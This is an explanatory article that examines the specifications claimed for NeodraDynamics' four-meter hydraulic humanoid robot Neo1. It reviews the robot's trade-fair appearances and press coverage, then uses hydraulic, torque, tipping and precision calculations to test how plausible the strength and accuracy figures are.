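# Neo1, the four-meter hydraulic robot from NeodraDynamics

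## What Neo1 is, who makes it and when it was shown

Neo1 is a humanoid robot about 4 meters tall that weighs about 1.2 tonnes. NeodraDynamics, the Beijing company that makes it, intends it for heavy and dangerous work. Łysoń (2026), in *Chiny mają czterometrowego giganta*, lists its intended jobs: assembling heavy components, moving cargo in ports, mining, clearing up after disasters, and maintaining underwater and nuclear installations. Hydraulics move 39 of the robot's 41 joints, and electric motors move the other two. The company calls this a hydraulic-electric hybrid drive and claims that the two arms together can handle 500 kg. Edwards (2026), in *Beijing company builds massive 13ft humanoid robot designed to tackle dangerous jobs*, citing the magazine New Atlas, describes Neo1 as a demonstration model that has yet to do any industrial work.

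Most of the figures for Neo1 come from NeodraDynamics. *China Builds Actual Giant Mecha* (Tangermann, 2026) gives some outside support for the robot's great height, citing photographs in which it towers over visitors at a trade fair. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a measurement of its weight, strength or precision.

### The company

The company's full English name is NeodraDynamics Robotics Technology (Beijing) Co., Ltd., according to its press release of December 1 (NeodraDynamics, 2026). Łysoń reports that it was founded in 2024 by specialists linked to Tsinghua University, one of China's leading engineering universities. "Linked to" could mean professors, graduates or former staff, and it does not show that the university has any part in the business. Edwards names the founder as Yang Tao.

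No reliable source has turned up for the company's Chinese name, its funding, or any work on hydraulics that Yang Tao or colleagues did before Neo1. Chinese company registers, patents and investment announcements use the Chinese name, so without it an outsider can't easily check the founding date or the owners. In October, Tangermann found that the company's website added hardly anything to the press release.

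NeodraDynamics has one known commercial partner, JD Industrial, the industrial-supplies business of the Chinese retailer JD.com. The two companies presented Neo1 together in October 2026. According to Łysoń, JD Industrial is to help find real uses for the robot and prepare pilot deployments. InternetUA's *Китай представив гігантського чотириметрового робота вагою 1,2 тонни* (2026) notes that NeodraDynamics had not named a price by mid-October.

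### From August to December 2026

The World Robot Conference, a large trade show in Beijing, opened on August 19, 2026 with more than 3,000 exhibits. The next day, the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) relayed a state television report on the robots there that were meant for dangerous places. Its article, *国产液电混驱超人形机器人首秀* (2026), described a hydraulic-electric "super-humanoid" about 4 meters tall, on public display for the first time. The robot spread its hands for the camera. Yang Tao, an exhibitor, said that machines with dexterous arms and a large load capacity could replace people in the deep sea and in nuclear settings. According to the same article, the drive produces forces ranging from kilograms to a thousand tonnes. The upper figure would suit an industrial press, but it cannot describe what a 1.2-tonne robot lifts.

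IT之家 gave neither the robot's name nor the company's, but it is safe to infer that the robot was Neo1 because the height, the unusual drive and the exhibitor's name all match. Łysoń also states that NeodraDynamics presented the design at the Beijing conference and revealed the five-fingered hands and the layout of the arms there. Edwards reproduced a message in which a robotics enthusiast who posts on X as CyberRobo recalled first seeing Neo1 at the conference.

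The second showing was the joint appearance with JD Industrial in October, at the China International Industry Fair in Shanghai. According to Łysoń, the first details of the drive and of the plans for industrial use came out there. The company issued an English-language press release around the same time, probably within a day or so of October 13, the time stamp in the file name of a picture in InternetUA's article.

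International coverage followed immediately. VnExpress' *Công ty Trung Quốc ra robot hình người cao 4 mét* (2026) appeared in Vietnam on October 16, the same day as Tangermann's English-language article. Polish and Ukrainian sites covered the story over the next two days.

A larger wave of coverage began on November 1. By then NeodraDynamics had already taken Neo1 to two trade shows, and the Beijing conference had opened more than ten weeks earlier, but much of the coverage read like news of a debut. The first article, Kardoudi's *Monstrous 13-foot mecha craves the dangerous jobs humans avoid* (2026) in New Atlas, said in its summary that NeodraDynamics had "unveiled" the robot. Edwards used the same verb on November 6. On November 7, Olivier (2026) covered the robot for French readers in *Neo1, le robot de quatre mètres qui veut s’occuper des gros travaux*, with the reservation that its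 performance had yet to match the figures. On November 11, the Greek site iefimerida.gr announced in the headline of *Η Κίνα παρουσίασε γιγάντιο ρομπότ 4 μέτρων που μπορεί να σηκώσει μισό* (2026) that China had presented a giant robot.

On December 1, NeodraDynamics issued another statement, titled *Embodied AI Robots Should Exceed Human Capability, Not Replicate It*, about the thinking behind the robot.

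### Actuators, hydraulic and electric

An actuator is the part of a machine that moves a joint, as muscles do in a human arm. Most of today's humanoid robots have electric actuators. An electric motor spins fast but turns with little force, so designers usually put gears between the motor and the joint to trade speed for force, as a low gear does on a bicycle.

In a hydraulic actuator, fluid under pressure pushes a piston or turns a rotor. The garage jack is the everyday case. Suppose that its hand pump has a piston of 1 square centimeter and its lifting piston has 20. A push of 100 newtons on the pump, about the weight of 10 kg, puts the oil under a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimeter. That pressure acts on every square centimeter of the lifting piston too, so the jack pushes upward with 2,000 newtons, enough to hold about 200 kg. In general the force is the pressure multiplied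 by the area of the piston:

F = p × A

The large piston pushes with more force than the pump piston but moves a shorter distance. The oil that leaves the small cylinder has to fill the large one, so the pump piston must travel 20 cm to raise the load by 1 cm.

A hydraulic robot's pump doesn't have to sit at the joint, so a light cylinder at the elbow can exert a force that would otherwise require a bulky motor and gearbox there. In *足式机器人液压驱动关键技术研究综述*, a review of hydraulic drives for legged robots, Yu, Li and colleagues credit these drives with a high power-to-weight ratio and a fast response. Makers of construction machinery also value getting a lot of force from a small part. Cardoso, interviewed in SAE Media's *Hydraulics Remain Relevant in Software-defined Future*, calls hydraulics the most effective way to achieve this high force density for digging, lifting and pushing.

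The drawbacks of hydraulics are just as familiar. A hydraulic machine needs pumps, hoses, seals and a way to shed heat, and as Łysoń notes, any leak can mean a costly stoppage. It also wastes energy. SAE's *Challenges and opportunities for electrifying machines* (2025) cites "parasitic losses", the energy hydraulic components use without doing useful work, as a reason to switch vehicles to electric drive. These losses matter most in battery-powered machines. Electric joints are easier to maintain and to control finely, which Łysoń gives as the reason the American company Boston Dynamics switched its humanoid Atlas to an all-electric design in 2024. NeodraDynamics' choice of hydraulics makes sense only if the work needs more force than electric joints of a similar size can supply.

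State television attributed Neo1's strength to "digital hydraulics" combined with electric motors. The term broadly covers hydraulic drives in which digital signals set the flow or position, but engineers use it for quite different devices. One design replaces a single adjustable valve with a row of simple on-off valves. For example, four valves that pass 1, 2, 4 and 8 liters a minute can together give any whole number of liters a minute from 0 to 15. In another design, each electrical pulse advances a piston by one small fixed step. Aalborg University in Denmark uses the term for a hydraulic transformer from its spin-out company HyNeron, which is meant to save energy in electric construction machinery. IT之家 did not explain which kind of digital hydraulics Neo1 has.

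### Degrees of freedom and payload

A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, and usually corresponds to one joint axis. A hinged door has one. A human arm, excluding the hand, has seven by the usual count: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one for rotating the forearm, as in turning a key, and two at the wrist. Łysoń gives the same number for each of Neo1's arms, and the two electric joints rotate the forearms.

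Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* describes a robot hand that has 25 degrees of freedom, one for each joint. The hand belongs to Neo, a 167 cm household robot from 1X Technologies, which is a different machine from Neo1. Neo1's 41 degrees of freedom have to cover its whole body. InternetUA mistakenly describes the 41 as the number of combinations of movements. It is the number of separate axes, which can be combined in endless ways. A higher count allows more postures but doesn't make the robot stronger or more precise.

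Payload is the mass a robot can hold or move, and it depends on how far from its body the robot holds the load. A heavy shopping bag is harder to hold at arm's length than against the hip because the torque, or turning effect, on the shoulder is greater. This torque equals the bag's weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the shoulder. A 10 kg bag puts about 20 newton-meters of torque on the shoulder when held 20 cm away, and about 59 newton-meters at 60 cm.

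Łysoń calculates that 500 kg held one meter in front of the robot's point of support produces a torque of about 4,900 newton-meters, not counting the weight of the arms or the effect of moving them. The actuators have to resist that torque, and the robot must not tip over. A payload figure is therefore incomplete without the distance at which the robot holds the load.

### Repeatability and accuracy

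Repeatability is how closely a robot returns to the same point on repeated tries, while accuracy is how closely it gets to the point it was told to reach. A driver who means to park 30 cm from the garage wall but stops between 49 and 51 cm from it every evening has excellent repeatability and poor accuracy.

A factory robot that repeats one movement all day mainly needs repeatability, because an engineer can correct a constant error once, when setting the positions. A robot that has to find a bolt with its cameras and then reach for it also needs accuracy, because nobody has corrected that movement in advance.

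Reports on Neo1 don't clearly distinguish accuracy from repeatability. Tangermann quotes the October press release's phrase "repeated positioning accuracy", most likely a literal translation of the Chinese term for repeatability. The fingertip figures in the press range from 0.001 to 0.01 millimeters.

### Teleoperation and scripted motion

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, moment by moment, as with a radio-controlled car. The person watches what happens and decides how to correct for it. In scripted motion, the robot performs a sequence of movements that someone set in advance, and it does not respond to its surroundings. An autonomous robot chooses its own movements based on what its sensors detect.

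A spectator often cannot tell which of these is being used. A film of 1X's household robot showed it changing light bulbs and picking grapes, but engineers had programmed some of the movements beforehand or steered them live, according to a *Wired* interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). For Neo1, Edwards relays New Atlas's account that a computer controlled the robot remotely by running a pre-programmed sequence. On that account, the demonstration was scripted, and "remotely" means that the computer was separate from the robot, not that a person steered it live.

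## What the company claims and what visitors saw

Most of Neo1's published specification comes from the press release NeodraDynamics issued for the October showing. Tangermann and InternetUA both link to it. A few details had already come out in August. The table lists the main claims, who reported them, and what a buyer would still have to ask.

| Claim | Reported by | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 m tall, 1.2 tonnes | Tangermann, Łysoń, Edwards | Whether the weight includes a pump and a power source |
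| 41 "active" degrees of freedom | Tangermann, quoting the October release | How they divide among legs, torso and hands |
| 39 hydraulic joints, 2 electric ones that rotate the forearms | Łysoń, Edwards | Fluid pressure |
| Seven axes in each arm, five-fingered hands | Łysoń, from the August showing | Number of axes in each hand |
| Hydraulic actuators of about 1 kg that push with tonnes of force | Łysoń, InternetUA | Exact force, length of stroke |
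| 500 kg for both arms together | Łysoń, Edwards, InternetUA | Reach, speed, holding time |
| Precision of 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01 mm | Tangermann; InternetUA; Edwards, citing The Independent | Load, test method |
| Radiation-resistant hydraulic modules | Łysoń, InternetUA | Radiation dose |
| Resistance to very high underwater pressure | Tangermann, quoting the October release | Depth |
| Forces from kilograms to a thousand tonnes | IT之家, relaying state television | Which machine produces them |

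### Joints, actuators and payload

An "active" degree of freedom is one with its own drive. Neo1's two arms account for 14 of the 41, which leaves 27 for the legs, waist, neck and hands. NeodraDynamics does not appear to have published the split, but each hand could have at most 13, even if the legs, waist and neck had none. A walking humanoid usually has about six in each leg. If Neo1 does too, it has about seven in each hand and one left for the waist or neck. 钟 counts 22 in the fingers and palm of the hand on 1X's household robot. Neo1's fingers probably move in a simpler way, which would suit gripping a lever better than threading a nut.

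The 39 hydraulic actuators weigh about 1 kg each, for a total of about 39 kg, or 3% of the robot's weight. That figure presumably leaves out the pump, oil and hoses, which the actuators need to work. Comparing a hydraulic actuator by weight with an electric one, which has its motor and gears inside, would therefore unfairly favor the hydraulic one.

Łysoń describes the force of each actuator as a load "counted in tonnes" and InternetUA as several tonnes, but neither gives an exact figure. As Łysoń points out, this doesn't mean that the robot can lift that much. An actuator usually pushes on a short lever close to the joint, while the load hangs at the far end of the arm. For example, an actuator pushing with a force of 3 tonnes at 5 cm from the elbow's axis would balance only 150 kg one meter from the axis, and less once the forearm's weight is included.

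The 500 kg payload is the most consistent figure in the coverage, but its meaning is not entirely clear. "Both arms together" could mean that the robot grips one 500 kg object with two hands, or that each arm can hold 250 kg separately. In the second case, loading only one arm is harder on the torso because the weight pulls the robot sideways. Łysoń describes the robot as manipulating 500 kg, while Tangermann describes it as carrying that much, which would mean moving around with it. Edwards compares the load to a small car, but most small cars weigh closer to a tonne.

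### Radiation, deep water and "4D" work

The headline of the October release presents Neo1 as an answer to "4D industrial challenges". Robot makers have long spoken of dull, dirty and dangerous jobs, but writers differ on the fourth D. In the passages Tangermann quotes, the company describes a responder for "sky, ground and sea" that would do aerial inspection, underground mining and deep-sea engineering. Edwards adds offshore oil and gas facilities and power infrastructure. It is unclear how a 1.2-tonne robot would do aerial inspection, though the company may mean work on tall structures.

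According to InternetUA, NeodraDynamics proposes its radiation-resistant hydraulic modules for handling nuclear fuel and maintaining equipment. Łysoń attributes the resistance only to selected modules. The distinction matters because cameras and computer chips are often among the first parts of a robot to fail under radiation, and a radiation-resistant actuator does not protect them. Claims of radiation resistance and underwater use also need to specify a dose and a depth, respectively. Water pressure rises by about one atmosphere every 10 meters, so a seal that holds in a harbor may fail on the ocean floor. The release's phrase "ultra-high underwater pressure" could cover a wide range of depths.

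### Three figures for precision

The reported precision figures differ by a factor of ten. Tangermann gives a fingertip precision of one micrometer (0.001 mm), InternetUA gives 0.005 mm, and Edwards gives 0.01 mm. Edwards attributes the figure to The Independent, which attributed it to NeodraDynamics. Kardoudi's summary in New Atlas describes the robot as "precise to a fraction of a hair's width". A human hair is about 0.07 mm thick, so that description fits all three figures.

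Tangermann's figure comes most directly from the company, since the same sentence quotes the October release. InternetUA also links to the release but credits its article to another Ukrainian site, Obozrevatel, so its figure passed through at least one more outlet. Edwards got the 0.01 mm figure from The Independent and does not name the company document behind it.

The release may contain more than one figure. Tangermann mentions "repeated positioning accuracy" and fingertip precision side by side, as if they were separate properties, and a company could well quote one number for a joint and another for a fingertip. A copying error is also possible. Geekweek Interia's *Chiny mają robotycznego giganta* (2026) shows how easily such errors occur, since its headline gives Neo1's height as almost 4 meters while its summary has the robot "weighing" 3 meters.

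InternetUA also merges two claims when it writes that Neo1 can place a half-tonne load to within 0.005 mm. The passages Tangermann quotes from the release don't connect the precision to the payload. An arm bends under a heavy load, so a precision measured with an empty hand would not hold when the robot is carrying half a tonne.

The loosest of the three figures, 0.01 mm, is the sensible one to test first, because a robot that misses it also misses the other two. Even 0.01 mm is demanding, since 钟 reports that 1X claims only ±0.2 mm for the hand of its household robot, a machine less than half Neo1's height. That is 20 times as coarse as 0.01 mm and 200 times as coarse as 0.001 mm. Calculation can test whether a 4-meter hydraulic robot could be that much more precise.

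### The thousand-tonne range

The largest figure given for Neo1 dates from August, when IT之家 repeated a claim from the state television report that the robot itself breaks through limits on force "from kilogram to thousand-tonne class" by combining digital hydraulics with electric motors. The headline repeats the range next to the robot's height, so a reader could easily conclude that Neo1 lifts a thousand tonnes.

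The thousand-tonne figure can't be right, because it is 2,000 times the company's own payload figure of 500 kg. Even if all 39 actuators pushed in the same direction with five tonnes of force each, the total would be only 195 tonnes.

The range is plausible for hydraulic drives in general, since an engineer can increase a drive's force by giving it a larger piston. At 3,000 newtons per square centimeter, a pressure common in construction machinery, a force of a thousand tonnes requires a piston about 65 cm across. A factory press can have one that size, but no joint in Neo1 has room for it. Most likely the exhibitor was describing hydraulic drives in general, and the description was mistakenly applied to Neo1 before the article was published.

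### What NeodraDynamics has not published

The coverage doesn't give the robot's price. It also omits the robot's speed, its power use, the distance at which the arms can hold 500 kg, and how any of the measurements were made, which makes the published numbers hard to use.

The faster a lift, the more power it takes. Raising 500 kg by one meter requires about 4,900 joules. Doing it in one second takes about 4.9 kilowatts, and doing it in ten seconds takes about 0.49 kilowatts, before losses in the pump and valves. The payload figure doesn't include a speed, so it could apply to a machine that lifts as slowly as a jack or to one with fast arms.

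Test methods matter most for precision. Under ISO 9283, the international standard for testing industrial robots' performance, a tester sends the robot to the same point 30 times and measures how much its final position varies. The robot's load, speed and temperature all affect the result. Nobody has reported the conditions under which NeodraDynamics obtained its precision figure, or whether the company measured it. The figure could be a design target or the smallest step that a joint sensor can register.

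Other robot makers publish such details, even for machines just reaching the market. For 1X's household robot, 钟 lists a load of about 8 kg per arm, a peak torque of 3.5 newton-meters at the joint at the base of the palm, and an 842 watt-hour battery that lasts about four hours, at an expected price of around $20,000. These are also the maker's claims, but outsiders could check some of them, which isn't possible for Neo1. The battery figures, for example, imply an average draw of roughly 210 watts, which someone with a meter could confirm or refute.

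### The state of the prototype

The fullest account of the actual machine comes from New Atlas, as relayed by Edwards. The demonstration model ran a scripted sequence, drew power through a cable, and had done no industrial work. Its AI system needed more training before it could operate on its own, and its walking was unfinished. The company was reportedly putting industrial uses ahead of walking and considering mounting the arms on a wheeled base.

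A visitor could have seen the cable, but the plan for a wheeled base and the order of priorities must have come from NeodraDynamics, directly or indirectly. This part of the account is more believable than the specification, because a company promoting a robot has more reason to overstate its strength than to claim falsely that its legs are unfinished.

The cable is a minor drawback for some uses, since underwater robots often work on one and a factory machine that stays in one place can plug in. But the demonstration did not show how long Neo1 could run without a cable, or how much weight a battery or engine would add to its 1.2 tonnes.

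InternetUA wrote in October that Neo1 had no intelligence of any kind, not even through a network connection, and that it could handle loads if someone programmed it to. On November 11, a headline on iefimerida.gr said, in the future tense, that the robot would run on artificial intelligence. Both reports fit New Atlas's account if the AI is still in development and the robot at the fair ran without it. NeodraDynamics' marketing is less careful to separate planned AI from existing AI: the title of its December 1 statement places Neo1 among "embodied AI robots", meaning robots in which an AI controls a physical body. The robot reportedly ran a fixed program in the demonstrations, and it would need much more than additional training to work independently.

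InternetUA reports that Neo1 can walk a little. This doesn't have to conflict with New Atlas, since unfinished walking may well include a few steps. However, the claim is best treated as unconfirmed, because InternetUA doesn't name a witness or describe an occasion when the robot walked, and the other accounts of the two fairs don't mention any steps.

A wheeled version would also make part of the specification obsolete. If the legs account for twelve of the 41 degrees of freedom, removing them would leave 29, and the height and weight would change. The arms, hands and payload claim would carry over, although the payload would depend on the base's width and weight.

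Tangermann, more skeptical than most, wrote in mid-October that the robot had yet to be seen in action and might be "vaporware", a product announced but never delivered. State television had already shown Neo1 moving two months earlier, when it spread its fingers, and New Atlas later described a programmed sequence. But Tangermann was right if "in action" means doing useful work, and nothing published since has shown Neo1 doing any. None of the accounts of the two fairs describes it picking up a heavy object.

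### What a trade-fair showing can establish

Two public appearances are good evidence that the machine exists, that it is very large and that at least some of its joints move. They also make an outright fake unlikely, since thousands of visitors could walk up to the stand. Anyone can estimate the robot's height from a photograph of a person next to it, but the photograph's source matters. The pictures with Tangermann's and Edwards's articles are credited to NeodraDynamics, and the one at the top of Łysoń's is labeled as made with AI. The August television report is the better source for the robot's appearance and size.

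Weight is harder to check. Visitors can't judge a robot's weight by eye, or tell whether the block in its hands is solid steel or a hollow prop. To support the 500 kg claim, the company would have to weigh a load in front of the audience and have the robot hold it at a measured distance long enough to show that the arms don't sink. Visitors can't judge precision by eye at all, because from a few meters away nobody can distinguish an error of 0.01 mm from one of 0.1 mm or even 0.5 mm.

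The exhibitor also chooses the movements, clears the floor and can rehearse the sequence until it works, so a smooth performance is little evidence of how the robot would cope with a pipe 10 cm from its programmed position. Admission to a fair doesn't mean the robot has passed a technical review. According to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots move from demonstrations to real-world applications* (2026), the Beijing conference drew 373 companies, and 311 of the products on show were new releases.

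According to the same article, exhibitors in earlier years had mostly shown that their robots could run and jump, but in 2026 they emphasized practical tasks. Humanoids at the conference inspected facilities, sorted goods, folded laundry and cooked. Some of those demonstrations may have been scripted too, but visitors could at least see whether the robots had folded the laundry. The reported highlight of Neo1's appearance at the conference was that it opened its hands.

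Łysoń expects an answer only from the pilot deployments that JD Industrial is to help prepare. In a pilot, the robot would handle a customer's own loads on the customer's schedule, and someone other than the maker would count the failures. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a site or date for a pilot.

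## Whether the strength and precision figures are physically plausible

Calculations support NeodraDynamics' strength claims much better than its precision claims. A hydraulic cylinder weighing about 1 kg can push with tonnes of force, and a 1.2-tonne robot can hold 500 kg without falling over if it keeps the load close. The whole arm is unlikely to achieve a precision of 0.01 mm, though a single part could. The company has published almost none of the dimensions needed for these calculations, so they rely on assumed lengths, such as the reach of the arm.

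### The hydraulic circuit

A hydraulic circuit uses pressurized oil to carry power from a motor to a joint. In the usual arrangement, described in *Investigations of a Robotic Testbed with Viscoelastic Liquid Cooled Actuators* (2017), a gasoline engine or electric motor spins a pump that pressurizes the fluid, a servo valve regulates it, and a piston applies the force.

The pump draws oil from a tank and pushes it into a high-pressure line. The servo valve, which a computer can open by very small amounts, connects that line to one end of a cylinder. The oil pushes the piston, and the piston's rod turns the joint, much as a cyclist's leg turns a crank. The piston also pushes the oil on its other side out through the valve and into a low-pressure return line. The oil comes back warm, so most machines cool it before it reaches the tank.

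The valve swaps the two connections to reverse the joint and closes both to hold it still, so that the trapped oil keeps the piston in place. This suits a machine that has to hold heavy things, because an electric motor without a brake must keep drawing current to do the same. *Bipedal Humanoid Hardware Design* (2021), a review of the technology, lists being able to stop under a heavy load without damage as one of the strengths of hydraulics.

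Some designs have no servo valve. Kawasaki's *Development of Electro-hydraulic Actuators for Robots* (2020) describes the Hydro Servo Muscle, an actuator for the legs of the company's humanoid Kaleido. Each cylinder has its own motor, pump and small tank, and the motor's speed sets the oil flow. Nobody has reported which arrangement Neo1 has. An actuator of about 1 kg probably has no room for a motor and a pump, so a shared pump for all 39 hydraulic joints is more likely.

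### The force of a small cylinder

Assume a piston 40 mm across and a pressure of 21 megapascals (MPa), about 210 times that of the atmosphere. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An electrohydraulic actuator for bipedal robots with active-passive combination*, chose the same pressure for a robot's knee. The piston has an area of 12.57 square centimeters, so its force is:

F = p × A = 21,000,000 Pa × 0.001257 m² ≈ 26,400 N

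That equals the weight of about 2.7 tonnes. A real cylinder delivers slightly less, because the oil on the other side of the piston pushes back and the seals rub. Hui and colleagues subtract both effects:

F = p₁A₁ − p₂A₂ − friction

Here p₁ and A₁ are the pressure and area on the driving side, and p₂ and A₂ are those on the return side, where the rod covers part of the piston. If the return side is still at 1 MPa and the rod is 16 mm thick, the oil there pushes back with about 1,100 N. That leaves a force of roughly 2.6 tonnes before subtracting friction.

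The claimed weight is also believable. A steel tube with a 40 mm bore, a 2.5 mm wall and a length of 12 cm weighs about 0.3 kg. A piston, a rod and two end caps bring the total to about 1.1 kg. At 21 MPa the stress in the wall is about 170 MPa, which ordinary structural steel can bear. Lighter metals would leave some of the claimed weight for a valve and a position sensor. However, a tube that short gives the piston only about 8 cm of travel, which limits how far the joint can turn.

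### From force to payload

Half of the claimed 500 kg is 250 kg per arm. Suppose one hand holds that load 1 meter from a joint, measured horizontally. The joint then has to resist this torque:

250 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1 m ≈ 2,450 N·m

A piston that pushes with 26,400 N produces a torque of 2,450 N·m if its line of push passes 9.3 cm from the joint's axis (2,450 / 26,400 ≈ 0.093 m). A robot 4 meters tall should have room for a lever arm of that length at the shoulder and elbow.

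A longer lever arm gives more torque but turns the joint less for the same piston travel. With a 9.3 cm lever arm, 8 cm of travel turns the joint by about 50 degrees. A 90-degree turn takes about 13 cm of travel, which requires a longer and slightly heavier cylinder. The lever arm also shrinks toward both ends of the movement, so the joint is weakest there.

The shoulder bears the most torque. At a reach of 2 meters, the torque from the load doubles to 4,900 N·m, and a 100 kg arm with its center of mass halfway along would add another 980 N·m. The designers would need two or three such cylinders at the shoulder, or wider ones.

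Even the fingers could be strong enough. If four fingers hook around a handle 10 cm from the knuckles and share 250 kg, each knuckle has to resist about 61 N·m. A piston 16 mm across, acting on a 1.5 cm lever arm, could supply that at 21 MPa. One such piston would fit in a hand more than twice the size of a human one, but several might not.

### The tipping limit

Łysoń names stability as one of the limits on Neo1's payload, so joint strength alone doesn't determine how much the robot can lift. A standing robot tips forward when the combined center of mass of robot and load passes the front edge of its feet. The robot's weight behind that edge has to counterbalance the load in front of it.

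Assume that the feet reach 0.4 meters ahead of the robot's own center of mass. The two sides balance when:

1,200 kg × 0.4 m = 500 kg × d

The distance d is 0.96 meters, measured forward from the front of the feet. Neo1 could therefore hold 500 kg no more than about 1.36 meters ahead of its center of mass.

The 1.36-meter limit is optimistic because it ignores the forward shift in the robot's weight when it extends its arms. If the two arms weigh 200 kg together and stretching them out moves their center of mass 0.7 meters forward, the whole robot's center of mass moves forward by about 12 cm. The limit then falls to about 1.08 meters, measured from the original center of mass. Fast movements also reduce it. A load that accelerates upward at 2 m/s² presses down as if it weighed about 600 kg, which would cut the original 1.36 meters to 1.20.

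Leaning back helps, because each 10 cm that the robot shifts its own center of mass backward lets it hold 500 kg 24 cm farther out. Walking makes balancing harder, since the robot has to balance on one foot at a time. A fall while carrying 500 kg could kill someone. A wide wheeled base would provide a much larger margin, and bolting the robot to the floor would practically remove the balance limit.

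The payload claim is therefore possible if the robot stands still and keeps the load within about a meter of its body. It is not credible for a free-standing robot at full reach unless its feet are unusually long or it leans far back.

### What other robot actuators achieve

Published actuators for human-sized robots are weaker than the assumed 40 mm cylinder, mainly because they are narrower. Kawasaki's Hydro Servo Muscle pushes with up to 6,000 N from a cylinder 22 mm across, which implies a pressure of about 16 MPa. Hui and colleagues required their knee actuator to produce more than 10,000 N. *Modeling and Application of Series Elastic Actuators* (2009) describes a hydraulic actuator with a built-in spring that can produce about 5,800 N (1,300 pounds of force).

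| Actuator | Force | Other details | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki Hydro Servo Muscle | 6,000 N (0.6 tonnes) | 156 mm stroke, up to 200 mm/s | Maker's specification |
| Knee actuator of Hui and colleagues | Over 10,000 N (1 tonne) | 55 mm stroke, 21 MPa | Design requirement |
| Hydraulic actuator with a spring | 5,800 N (0.6 tonnes) | Adjusts its force up to 50 times a second | Developers' figure |
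| Assumed cylinder, 40 mm piston | 26,400 N (2.7 tonnes) | 80 mm stroke, 21 MPa, about 1.1 kg | Calculation |
| Neo1 | "Tonnes" | About 1 kg | Maker's claim |

Weights are harder to compare. Kawasaki does not give one for its actuator. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) puts the power of hydraulic actuators at about 2,000 watts per kilogram, compared with 500 for natural muscle and 100 for ordinary electric motors. Both the hydraulic figure and the 1 kg given for Neo1's actuators may leave out the weight of the pump. *Modeling and Application of Series Elastic Actuators* states that its weights exclude pumps, energy sources and accumulators (vessels that store oil under pressure).

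A hydraulic robot's power supply can be much heavier than its actuators, so the weight of Neo1's cylinders reveals little about the weight of the whole drive. *Research Status and Development Trend of Hydraulic Control System* (Zhai, Yu and Jin, 2018) describes a portable power unit for robots that weighs 27 kg and delivers 2.3 kilowatts of hydraulic power. That is about 85 watts per kilogram, slightly less than the figure for an electric motor, though the comparison isn't quite fair because an electric motor also needs a battery or a cable.

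Complete arms are a better comparison. *Prototyping Force-Controlled 3-DOF Hydraulic Arms for Humanoid Robots* (Izawa and Hyon, 2016) describes arms built at Ritsumeikan University in Japan that weigh 4 kg each and have three hydraulic joints. The system was tested with a 10 kg payload, 2.5 times the weight of one arm. X-Humanoid, a robotics center in Beijing, lists a rated load of 4 kg for the 6 kg electric arm of its humanoid Tiangong 2.0. The comparison supports NeodraDynamics' choice of hydraulic drive, but it doesn't prove that hydraulic arms are four times as strong for their weight, because the Ritsumeikan figure comes from a laboratory test and excludes the pump.

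That advantage shrinks as such an arm gets bigger. Suppose an engineer enlarges the Ritsumeikan arm 2.3 times in every dimension, roughly the ratio of 4 meters to a person's height. The pistons' area, and with it their force, grows about 5.2 times. The lever arms and the reach lengthen by the same factor, so their effects cancel out. The arm could then handle about 52 kg instead of 10, but its own weight would grow about twelvefold, to 48 kg.

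Neo1's claimed 250 kg per arm is nearly five times that 52 kg. The claim could still be true, because 10 kg was a test load and may have been well below the arm's limit. NeodraDynamics could also have used wider pistons relative to the robot's size or raised the pressure. Either change requires stronger and heavier parts throughout the arm.

### What 0.01 mm means at the end of an arm

The loosest of the published precision figures is the 0.01 mm that Edwards relays. Assume that Neo1's arm reaches 2 meters from shoulder to fingertip. This is generous, since the 600 mm arm of the 173 cm Tiangong 2.0 would be about 1.4 meters long on a robot of Neo1's height. If only the shoulder moves, an error of 0.01 mm at the fingertip corresponds to this angle:

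0.00001 m ÷ 2 m = 0.000005 radians

To resolve five millionths of a radian, a sensor at the shoulder would have to distinguish more than 1.2 million positions per turn. Such sensors exist, but the drive would also have to move the joint in steps that small. With a lever arm of 9.3 cm, the piston would have to stop within half a thousandth of a millimeter of the right place. Moving a 40 mm piston that far takes about a hundredth of a drop of oil.

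Friction makes such small movements difficult. A seal sticks to the cylinder wall until the pressure overcomes the friction, and then the piston jumps. The cylinder also starts to move slightly after the oil begins to flow. Kawasaki's engineers found that this delay made their actuator vibrate persistently at low speeds and light loads. They greatly reduced the vibration by making the controller respond less strongly in those conditions. They also replaced a brass bearing that had caused a lot of friction with one made of PTFE, the slippery plastic used on frying pans.

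Oil also compresses slightly, so a loaded cylinder behaves like a stiff spring. If the column of oil behind the piston is 10 cm long and has a typical stiffness of 1.5 gigapascals, adding 40 g to the hand at a reach of 2 meters lowers the fingertip by 0.01 mm when the valve is closed. A controller can correct this error because the sensor at the joint detects the movement.

The same sensor can't detect bending in the arm beyond the joint. If the arm were a steel tube 2 meters long and 15 cm across, with a wall 1 cm thick, a 250 kg load at the end would bend it by about 2.9 mm, and adding or removing 1 kg would move the tip by more than 0.01 mm. A real arm would bend more because its joints and bearings also flex.

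Temperature is the simplest problem. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so 2 meters of it grows by about 0.024 mm per degree. Half a degree of warming is enough to exceed the 0.01 mm precision figure, and warm oil flows through the structure of a hydraulic arm.

Bending and expansion reduce accuracy more than repeatability. An arm that always carries the same load at the same temperature bends by the same amount each time, so it still returns to the same point. Neo1 would not have such steady conditions in its intended work, handling loads of different weights in mines and ports.

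Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect on a real electric arm in *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*. Their KUKA KR30-3 industrial robot has a rated payload of 30 kg and a reach of 2,033 mm, almost exactly the reach assumed here. They warmed it up, moved it to thousands of positions and tracked its tool with a laser. Their final analysis used 4,571 positions and tested how well a mathematical model could predict the tool's actual position.

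A model that corrected only for the arm's dimensions left an average error of 0.102 mm. Adding the effects of bending, temperature and imperfect gears reduced the error to 0.027 mm. That is still almost three times Neo1's 0.01 mm figure, even in a laboratory with a constant load. Most hydraulic joints have no gears, which removes one source of error, but the pins that connect a cylinder to a joint can have some play.

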